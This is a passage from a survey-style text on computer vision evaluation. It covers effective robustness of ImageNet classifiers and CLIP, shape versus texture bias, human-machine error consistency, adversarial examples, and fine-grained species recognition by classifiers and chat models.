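A network that is more accurate overall usually scores higher on tests like these too, so it is hard to tell whether a new method helps specifically with unfamiliar pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example of two networks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Network A scores 80% on the original test and 75% on a shifted one, while Network B scores 90% and 76%. B scores higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

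Their solution is to compare each network with what its original score predicts. They fit a curve $\beta$ through the results of ordinary ImageNet networks and define effective robustness as

$$\rho = \text{shifted accuracy} - \beta(\text{original accuracy})$$

If the shifted test were ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' line could serve as $\beta$. The predicted accuracy would be $1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6\%$ for A and $79.7\%$ for B. Effective robustness would then be +6.4 points for A and −3.7 for B, compared with about zero for an ordinary network.

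The definition is useful because ordinary networks follow the curve closely. Across the 204 networks that Taori and colleagues tested, the original ImageNet score explained practically all the variation in the ImageNetV2 score ($r^2 = 1.00$) and 95% of the variation in the ObjectNet score. ImageNet-A is an exception because its photographs were chosen from those that ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score near zero on it, and scores rise steeply among stronger networks.

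Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how such a line can arise. Give each photograph a difficulty $\tau$ and each network a skill $s$, and let the network be right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$. If the difficulties in a test set also follow a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network's accuracy on the set is

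$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A harder test set has a higher $\mu$, so the number inside the brackets drops by the same amount for every network. If it drops by 0.4, a network with 80% accuracy falls to 67% and one with 60% falls to 44%. The order stays the same and the stronger network loses slightly less, as in the data. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration. It assumes that all networks find the same photographs difficult. A network that found different things difficult could rise above the line.

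By 2020 very few had done so. Taori and colleagues tested 86 networks that had been built or trained to be robust, for instance against artificially altered images, and most gained nothing on natural photographs. Only training on more varied data helped on several test sets, and only slightly. On the four sets collected differently from ImageNet, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, but one trained on 300 million Google photographs fell slightly below the line.

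### CLIP rises above the line

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and the text belong together and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a photograph, the user supplies a phrase such as "a photo of a husky" for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the model picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on the benchmark's labelled examples.

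In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. The table shows the results in percent.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 |
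| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 |

For a score of 76.2%, the line predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2, almost exactly what the ResNet got. CLIP's effective robustness was 5.7 points on ImageNetV2 and far larger on the other sets. Part of the gap on ImageNet-A comes from how its makers selected the photographs, which lowers the scores of any network similar to ResNet-50. The sketches and ObjectNet were not selected this way.

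Test photographs might also have been among the 400 million training pictures. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for pictures from 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 percentage points. ObjectNet's pictures could not have been in the training data, because ObjectNet was newer.

Radford and colleagues then adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to its outputs on ImageNet's training photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on the sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Accuracy improved noticeably only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. Most of what the model learned from ImageNet's photographs therefore helped only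 on photographs collected in the same way, which fits the audits' finding that classifiers learn ImageNet's labelling habits.

### Was it the captions or the pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in many ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and the training objective that pulls matching pairs together.

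"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on captions explains CLIP's robustness. The test needed pictures with both labels and captions, so the researchers traced 463,622 ImageNet training photographs back to Flickr and recovered the owners' titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one network on these pictures with the captions, using CLIP's method, and another with the ordinary labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two did about equally well on the other test sets, and much worse than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

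The next experiment kept the web pictures but removed nearly all the language. The team took 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training is known to produce robust models. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then taught it ImageNet's categories from the 11% of pictures whose captions contained exactly one category name, which a word search can find without a language model. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same pictures with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

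The other possible causes did not explain the robustness either. Changing the prompts, even to random words, altered robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Training with objectives like CLIP's on ImageNet pictures produced little or no robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves a network on the same line, so size alone cannot be the cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the pictures is the main cause, and that captions help indirectly, because they let researchers use hundreds of millions of varied pictures without labelling them.

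The models in these experiments were much weaker than CLIP, and nobody outside OpenAI could examine CLIP's training pictures. But later work points to the same conclusion. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that models trained on several web collections were all robust, while those trained on ImageNet photographs with captions were not. Adapting the robust models to ImageNet again removed part of their advantage.

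CLIP can do badly on pictures unlike those it was trained on. It got only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits right, fewer than a basic statistical classifier working on the raw pixels, and Radford and colleagues found almost nothing resembling MNIST in the training data. They take this as a sign that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of such networks, and that training on such a varied collection mostly makes fewer pictures unfamiliar. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP had an advantage on natural photographs but generally not on the paper's other tests.

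Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for models trained on the web, because it treats ImageNet as the familiar test and everything else as unfamiliar. To these models, ImageNet is one more kind of picture. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, note that the training data and the choice of reference test both affect the relation. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that CLIP's advantage shrinks when the prediction also takes into account accuracy on pictures like those CLIP trained on. CLIP still scores higher on ObjectNet and the sketches, which is what a user would care about.

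### Which gaps have closed

Larger models of the same type have since scored higher. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for Google's CoCa and for the largest version of Perception Encoder, which Meta released in April 2025 and trained on billions of captioned pictures.

| Test set | CoCa (2022) | Perception Encoder (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
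| ObjectNet | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 96.5 | – |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 77.6 | – |

For the best models, the gaps on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A have closed. Perception Encoder scores higher on both than on ImageNet itself. This comparison somewhat overstates how well it handles the new photographs, because ObjectNet's test uses 113 categories and ImageNet-A has 200, and choosing among fewer names is easier. But a ResNet-101 had the same advantage and scored 33% on ObjectNet and 3% on ImageNet-A. The gap on ImageNetV2 has shrunk from about 11 points to about 5. CoCa still scores nearly 9 points lower on sketches than on ImageNet.

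Smaller models have not caught up. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, retested a widely used mid-sized CLIP model from 2021. It scored 66.7% on ImageNet and averaged 57.2% on ImageNetV2, -A, -R and -Sketch, including 47.9% on ImageNet-A. They also tried more than 20 methods that adjust a model to the unlabelled test pictures as they arrive. The best method raised the average to 63.0% but also raised the ImageNet score, leaving a gap of more than 7 points. Artificially altered images are a separate weakness. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that resizing or warping a picture could lower the scores of current chat-style models by up to 34 points.

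### Soap in Nepal

All of these test sets have a geographic bias. Most of ImageNet's photographs come from websites whose users live mainly in North America and Europe, and ObjectNet's come from the homes of Mechanical Turk workers. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance de Vries and colleagues at Facebook tested five commercial recognition services on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes in some 50 countries, labeled with each family's monthly income.

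The services were about 10 points less accurate for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. They were 15 to 20 points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Some things look different in poorer homes. For example, the services labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food but recognised a British pump dispenser. Other things look the same but appear in a different setting, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom.

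Web-scale training has not removed this gap. In 2023 Megan Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 models, including CLIP models, on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a newer collection of everyday objects photographed in six world regions. Every model's accuracy differed between regions, by 7 to 20 points. Gains on ImageNet came with gains up to 2.5 times as large on sets like ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as on these household photographs. The best models had regional differences more than three times as large as the weakest models did, because newer models had improved most where accuracy was already high. In early experiments, retraining only the last layer on more representative pictures cut the differences by over two-thirds.

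### Other kinds of picture

Doctors, farmers and biologists who use these networks usually have their own categories and retrain an ImageNet network on their own pictures. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that ImageNet scores alone do not show progress on other image tasks, and that researchers who infer such progress need evidence for the assumptions behind that inference.

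The evidence is mixed on whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on other datasets. In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues found that they usually did after retraining, but many of the datasets tested also consisted of pictures from the web. In 2023, Alex Fang, Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets built for practical problems, including photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, satellite images, pictures of diseased cassava leaves and retinal scans. On several of the six, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better after retraining. On some, adding altered copies of the training pictures helped when switching to a better ImageNet network did not.

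## Do machines recognise objects by the same features as people?

Two observers can score the same on a set of photographs even if one recognises a cat by its outline and the other by its fur. Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show that networks and people use the same features, because outline, fur and background usually appear together. Researchers therefore alter pictures so that these features no longer appear together, and show the same pictures to people and networks.

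### A cat with elephant skin

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues at the University of Tübingen published the best-known experiment on this question. They made pictures that combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with the wrinkled skin of an elephant. To make the cat picture, a program adjusted the pixels until the layout matched a photograph of a cat and the small-scale patterns matched a close-up of elephant skin.

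People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that cut off further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories. To get comparable answers from the networks, the researchers combined the 1,000 ImageNet scores into the same 16 categories. Neither "cat" nor "elephant" is a wrong answer to such a picture. The researchers ignored answers that matched neither and calculated

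$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People almost always identified objects by shape, while all four networks leaned towards texture. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* points out that far more pixels in a picture carry texture than lie on an object's edge, and that a network's first layers detect local features.

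Texture is also enough to classify many ImageNet images. In the same year Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that scores patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and averages the results, ignoring where the patches lie. It cannot use the overall shape of anything larger than a patch, yet its top-5 error was 12.4%, close to that of the 2013 contest winner.

### What changes the preference

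Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet's training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Both networks had the same design, so the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. Katherine Hermann and colleagues found in 2020 that randomly cropping training photographs, a common practice, strengthens the preference for texture, and that blurring them or changing their colours weakens it.

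Larger models trained on more pictures relied more on shape, even though the pictures had not been repainted. A Google network with 22 billion parameters reached a shape bias of 87% in 2023. In the same year, researchers turned Imagen, a Google program that generates pictures from text, into a classifier, and it scored 99%, slightly above people.

Shape bias counts only the pictures in which a model names either the shape or the texture, so a model can have a high shape bias and still be bad at recognising shapes. A network that matched the shape in 8% of pictures, the texture in 2% and neither in 90% would have a shape bias of 80%. The raw rates are more informative. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 paper in *PLOS ONE*, reports them for five strong networks shown only an object's outer contour, filled with another object's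 texture. The networks named the shape more often than the texture, in 35% of trials against 27%, but people named the shape in 87%.

### Disagreement over the texture result

Other experiments had different results. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had already argued in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained on photographs develop a sensitivity to shape much like people's and can recognise many objects from shape alone.

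*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measured how much accuracy survives when one cue is weakened, instead of putting cues in conflict. The researchers cut photographs into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with texture weakened and 83% with overall shape disrupted. Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy most for both networks and people, but people lost less, keeping 76% of their accuracy.

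The two experiments are compatible. A network that can recognise a cat from either its fur or its ears may rely on the fur when the two conflict and still do well when the fur is gone. The suppression methods are also imperfect. Shuffling large pieces of a photograph leaves plenty of shape, because a ninth of the image can contain a whole head. The suppression experiment is good evidence that ResNet-50 does not depend on texture alone, but weaker evidence about how well it uses an object's overall outline.

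In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, Kayyam (2026) attributes the conflicting results largely to differences in method. Kayyam also argues that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data or altered training pictures will not fix it. The jump from 22% to 81% after training on repainted photographs is hard to reconcile with this argument, at least if texture bias means which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict.

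*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) introduced a better test, which measures whether a network can use the arrangement of parts at all. Each pair of pictures is made of the same pieces, arranged to show a different object in each picture. A model gets credit only if it recognises both, so texture cannot help it. A network limited to small patches scored at chance, as expected. Among 86 models, the highest scores went to transformers (networks that can relate distant parts of a picture in every layer) trained without category labels or on pictures paired with text. Models that scored well also coped better with noise and relied more on the object than on its background.

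### Noise, blur and backgrounds

People once had a large advantage over networks in unfamiliar conditions. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks on 12 kinds of altered picture, including ones with added noise or low contrast. The networks were about as good as people on clean photographs but usually got worse faster as the alterations increased. Training a network on one kind of noise made it better than people on that kind but often did not help with another, even one that looks nearly the same to a person.

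ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, turned such alterations into a standard test. It applies 15 distortions, including noise, blur, fog and heavy image compression, to the validation photographs at five intensities. The top-1 accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 falls from 76% on the original photographs to an average of about 39% on the distorted ones.

Networks also rely on shortcuts, features such as the background that appear with an object in the training photographs but do not define it. In 2020 Kai Xiao and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups, such as birds, insects and fish, and pasted objects from one photograph onto the backgrounds of others. Networks could often guess the group from the background alone. For up to 87.5% of the objects that a network recognised, the team could find a background that made the network give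 the wrong answer. More accurate networks depended less on backgrounds, so on ImageNet at least, progress has reduced this fault.

### Error consistency

Another way to compare two observers is to check whether they get the same pictures wrong. Two very accurate observers agree on most pictures even if they work in completely different ways, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure in 2020 that corrects for this, called error consistency:

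$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 90% of pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ and both wrong on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 88%, then

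$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

In 100 pictures, this means they share four mistakes, compared with the one expected by chance. A $\kappa$ of 1 means they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means less overlap than chance.

The 2020 study found that convolutional networks shared many mistakes with one another, even when their designs differed. Their $\kappa$ with people was only a little above zero, and people agreed with each other considerably more. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and found that those trained on far more pictures often agreed more with people, but a substantial gap remained.

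In the 2014 ImageNet comparison, Karpathy and GoogLeNet agreed on 1,382 of 1,500 photographs, which works out to a $\kappa$ of about 0.30. For Karpathy and the second annotator, $\kappa$ is about 0.23, but they both labelled only 204 photographs, too few to show that either pair was more alike. Two people can make quite different mistakes when the task depends on knowing dog breeds, so a low $\kappa$ does not always mean a different kind of vision.

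A difference in accuracy also limits $\kappa$. If a person is right on 60% of pictures and a network on 90%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 30%, so they can agree on at most 70%. The agreement expected by chance is 58%, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.29 even if the person also misses every picture that the network misses.

### Distortions that the web does not contain

The web pictures used to train models include blur, noise and compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures with distortions like ImageNet-C's in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar pictures. The researchers designed six artificial distortions, each at five intensities, that they expected to be rare or absent online.

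The researchers applied the distortions to ImageNet validation photographs from 16 broad categories, such as boat, snake and chair. In a dark laboratory, 19 students looked at each picture for up to 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a category, with a cash bonus for good scores. The researchers also tested 58 image models. The table compares the best model with the best person in each condition. The last two columns give one large model's percentage accuracy before and after training on the distortions.

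| Distortion | Best model against best person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures with matching colours | similar | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Horizontal strips and colour layers shifted | similar | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Picture redrawn as bent vertical lines | similar, people ahead at the highest intensity | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Covered with squares, circles and stars | model far ahead | 64.4 | 89.8 |
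| Covered with patches of other pictures | model far ahead | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Checkerboard of bright and dark squares | model far ahead | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The improvement after training shows that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify most objects. The improvement is not a fair measure of the model's ordinary ability, because the model was trained on the same distortions used in the test.

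Li and colleagues give further evidence that the distortions in LAION-C are new to web-trained models. By a standard measure of the distance between picture collections, LAION-C is farther from the web pictures than ImageNet-C is (about 70 against 40). Models score lower on LAION-C too, but this is weaker evidence, since a distortion can also be hard because it destroys information.

Each student saw only about 20 pictures per combination of distortion and intensity, so the best score among the 19 partly reflects luck, which favours people in the comparison. The time limit worked against people, who might have done better with longer to study a cluttered picture.

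The error consistency ($\kappa$) between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4. Some of the low values may reflect the limit on $\kappa$, because the models were far more accurate than people on half of the distortions. Li and colleagues conclude that the strongest models beat people by using different strategies, probably including background pixels, but they did not test which features the models used.

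### When only the outline is left

In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in the journal *iScience* that seems to show the opposite. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks with many different designs and training methods. Some pictures were plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the details but removed the usual overall shape.

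No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) calls this a structural problem rather than one of data or scale, but also reports that the study's leading explanation is that the networks were trained on large sets of photographs in which texture predicts the label. If that explanation is right, different training pictures could help.

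### Why the two studies differ

LAION-C images and silhouettes differ mainly in which visual clues they keep. LAION-C covers, shifts or recolours photographs, but each picture still contains some texture, colour, local shape and background. A model that can combine many weak clues does well on these pictures, while a person may struggle to recognise the object through the clutter. A silhouette has no texture or inner detail, so the same model loses most of those clues.

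The results also depend on which models are tested. Li and colleagues compared the best model with the best person in each condition, and say that older networks would have lowered the averages. The New York team described a weakness across a large and varied group of networks. The strongest models can therefore come out ahead in one study while networks in general fall short in the other. People and networks behaved differently in both studies, and neither supports the idea that networks have come to recognise objects as people do.

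The silhouette results do not establish Voss's suggestion that the same weakness would stop networks recognising a partly hidden pedestrian or a car in fog. Objects that are partly hidden or in fog still show some texture and colour, and the best models tested on LAION-C beat people on pictures partly covered by other shapes.

Training on more pictures may also narrow the gap between machines and people at recognising objects from their outlines. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people on everyday objects whose outlines were broken into dots or short line segments, with varying amounts of the outline left. People chose among 12 categories and did well even when little of the outline remained. Most of the more than 1,000 models tested did barely better than chance, but the largest, trained on about 5 billion pictures, began to approach human accuracy. Like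 people, these models did better with line segments, which show the direction of the outline, than with dots.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 58% confidence. For each pixel, they calculated whether brightening or darkening it would increase the network's error, then changed it slightly in that direction. The network classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

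In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the invisible changes that make a network misclassify a picture are not just noise. They altered training pictures so that a network classified, for example, a dog as a cat, and then labelled that picture "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures, which look mislabelled to people, still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. So the patterns that people cannot see do predict the category. High accuracy on ordinary photographs does not protect a network against such changes, because accuracy measures average performance and the changes are chosen to make the network fail.

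### Are the comparisons fair?

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone warned that a difference in scores between people and machines may come from the test rather than from the abilities it is meant to measure. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do in principle, from performance, what they do in a particular situation. A child who understands a rule may still fail a test of it if the instructions are confusing. Firestone argued that people and machines can likewise perform differently because they face different limits. For example, human eyes see fine detail only at the centre of gaze, while a network receives every part of a picture equally sharply. He recommended giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or fitting the task to each.

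Adversarial examples are one of his cases. He and Zhenglong Zhou showed people pictures that had fooled networks, including patterns that look like television static, and asked them to guess which label the machine had given. People chose the machine's label much more often than chance. They can therefore see some of what the network responded to, even though they would not mistake the pattern for the object. A person asked "what is this?" can also give answers that a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot, such as "a pattern that looks a bit like an armadillo".

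The cue-conflict test partly meets Firestone's demands. People and networks had the same 16 categories, and the brief display limited people to roughly one quick pass over the picture, which is all a network gets. But the question was ambiguous. People seem to take "which object is this?" as a question about shape, and nobody can tell an ordinary classifier which cue to use. Hermann and colleagues also found that the inner layers of texture-biased networks contain more shape information than their answers show. The 2019 result is therefore reliable evidence of which cue networks favour, but less reliable evidence of what they can detect.

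The *PLOS ONE* experiment has a similar mismatch, because people were told whether to name the shape or the texture, while the networks received just the picture. The paper's defence is that the networks' shape and texture answers together made up only 61% of trials. Even if every texture answer had been a shape answer, the networks would still have fallen short of the 87% that people reached. This is a strong defence of the gap in shape recognition, but not of the comparison of biases, because people were told which cue to prefer and the networks were not.

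In LAION-C, people and models were tested under unequal conditions, mainly in time and familiarity. The distorted pictures were made from ImageNet photographs, and many of the models had already been adapted to ImageNet. The students saw each picture only briefly, after a couple of practice rounds. The result is therefore safest as a claim about quick recognition. With five minutes per picture, the ranking of students and models might change on the cluttered ones.

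People had an advantage in the silhouette study because they have seen shadows, road signs and picture books since childhood, whereas most of the photographs used to train networks contain texture. A fairer test would first give networks some practice with silhouettes of other objects. The contour study did something similar for some models, fitting a small classifier to the network's outputs on fragmented pictures of other objects, ten per category at each level of fragmentation. This is still far less practice than people have had, so some of the gap between people and networks may come from experience rather than from how networks process a picture.

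## How well do machines tell closely related categories apart?

The experiments on shape and texture used broad categories such as cat, boat and chair. Many of ImageNet's categories are much narrower, and 78% of the mistakes that remained after the Google team's 2022 review were fine-grained ones. Such categories are hard to tell apart because they differ only slightly, while members of the same category can vary a lot. A Norfolk terrier and a Norwich terrier differ mainly in whether the ears fold over or stand up. A male mallard has a green head, but the female is streaky brown and looks more like the female of another duck species than like the male. Age, season and camera angle add further variation. A program that judges by overall similarity will therefore mix up species, so it has to learn the few features that distinguish them.

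ImageNet favoured machines at telling closely related categories apart, because the machines had trained on far more pictures of each dog breed than Karpathy or the later labellers, who were computer scientists, not dog breeders.

### What experts found in the wildlife labels

Experts have also found that many of the animal labels are wrong. In 2015 Grant Van Horn and colleagues worked with bird experts to check ImageNet and the Caltech birds set, a standard test with 200 species, and found label error rates of at least 4%. In 2022 Sasha Luccioni and David Rolnick had ecologists check the 13,450 validation photographs in ImageNet's 269 wild animal categories. About 12% of the labels were wrong, and in some categories more than 90% were.

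Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the validation photographs of four categories from the weasel family, 50 in each:

| Category | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|
| Mink | 68% |
| Weasel | 44% |
| Polecat | 32% |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% |

The black-footed ferret is an endangered North American species, but its WordNet entry also lists the plain word "ferret". As a result, 80% of the photographs in the category show domestic ferrets and only one shows the right species. In the mink category, 30% of the photographs are too blurred, distant or obstructed for an expert to identify the animal.

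In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the same group tested several models on 159 of these photographs, after renaming the ferret category "domestic ferret". The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The first two models are dedicated classifiers, SigLIP 2 matches pictures to text, and GPT-4o is a chat model.

| Model | Official labels | Expert's labels |
|---|---|---|
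| EfficientNet-L2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| EVA-02 | 73.6 | 80.5 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 67.9 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 84.3 |

The classifiers led on the official labels but trailed on the expert's, another sign that they had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns. Of the 65 photographs that the expert identified as domestic ferrets, 20 had the official label "polecat". EVA-02 recognised 60% of the 65, and GPT-4o recognised all of them. The sample is small, and GPT-4o's overall lead over EVA-02 was only six photographs, which could be due to chance. SigLIP 2's lead of 18 is less likely to be.

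### Programs against naturalists

Few studies have compared programs with experts on the same photographs. LifeCLEF, a yearly evaluation of species identification programs, did so in 2018, with 19 programs from four research teams and nine botanists who specialised in French plants. The best programs did better than some of the botanists but worse than the best. In 2019 the organisers repeated the comparison with plants from the Guiana Shield and the northern Amazon, for which far fewer labelled photographs exist, and the programs did much worse than the best experts. A program's performance relative to experts therefore seems to depend heavily on how many labelled photographs it learned from.

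The larger tests compare programs with naturalists only indirectly. On iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of wild plants and animals, users identify the species in each other's photographs. An identification counts as "research grade" once at least two-thirds of the users who weighed in agree. Researchers have built several test sets from these photographs. One from 2018 covers 8,142 species, and in 2021 a network by Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook named the right species in 86.8% of the photographs it was tested on. That score is high for so many species, but it measures agreement with the users, who could also see where and when each photograph was taken. Such sets also usually leave out photographs on which the users could not agree.

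Chat models do far worse without a list to choose from. In *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) collected 31,885 research-grade photographs of 3,442 bird species and asked chat models "What is the species of this bird?" They compared the answers with those of models that match pictures to text, including BioCLIP, which was trained on pictures of living things labelled with their scientific names. The table shows how often each model got the species right, and how often it got at least the genus, the group of closely related species to which the bird belongs.

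| Model | Species | Genus |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (largest version tested) | 7.7% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% |
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% |

The two chat models identified the right genus about half the time, and when they did, they picked the right species about a quarter of the time. Random guessing within the right genus would succeed about 7% of the time, because the 3,442 species belong to 248 genera. So the models told closely related species apart better than chance, but not well.

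The test was demanding for chat models. Lawrence and colleagues set reasoning to the minimum and allowed no tools. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones with time to reason may do much better. A later version of BioCLIP got 41% of the species right, but more than half of the test photographs were also in its training data. Lawrence and colleagues did not test any birdwatchers.

### Cars, aircraft and other lists

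*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares chat models with networks designed for fine-grained recognition. The first column of figures gives the accuracy of LLaVA, an open chat model, after extra training on each dataset. The second gives the accuracy of a simple classifier applied to the output of a multimodal model's vision encoder.

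| Test set | Chat model | Simple classifier on the encoder | Specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech birds (200 species) | 85.6 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 86.5 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Stanford Cars (196 models) | 90.6 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| Food-101 (101 dishes) | 95.3 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| FGVC Aircraft (100 variants) | 66.2 | 78.9 | 95.4 |

The chat model trails the specialised network by 3 to 11 points on four of the sets and by 29 on aircraft. LLaVA is a small model from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. But Yu and colleagues also tested newer models without extra training, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all of them did worse as the categories became narrower. In their tests, InternVL3, another open model, answered multiple-choice questions about the Caltech birds correctly more than 99% of the time when telling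 birds from insects, about 91% when telling an albatross from a gull, and 61% when telling one albatross species from another. On true-or-false questions about the species it scored 62%, where guessing would score 50%.

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, compared chat models with their own vision encoders. They tested 15 open models on ImageNet and on sets of flowers, pets and dishes. Each question had five options, and the four wrong ones were those that a separate CLIP-type model found most similar to the photograph. The chat model Molmo averaged 68.4%, while its encoder, used alone as a classifier, scored 86.7%. The best chat model, Qwen2-VL, was 4.6 points behind its encoder. Chat models with similar scores on general tests of visual question answering could be 19 points apart on this test, so a good general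 score does not guarantee that a model can tell similar categories apart.

### Why the species name goes missing

A chat model of this kind has a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network that connects the two. Researchers have tested three explanations for the lost accuracy, and each has some support.

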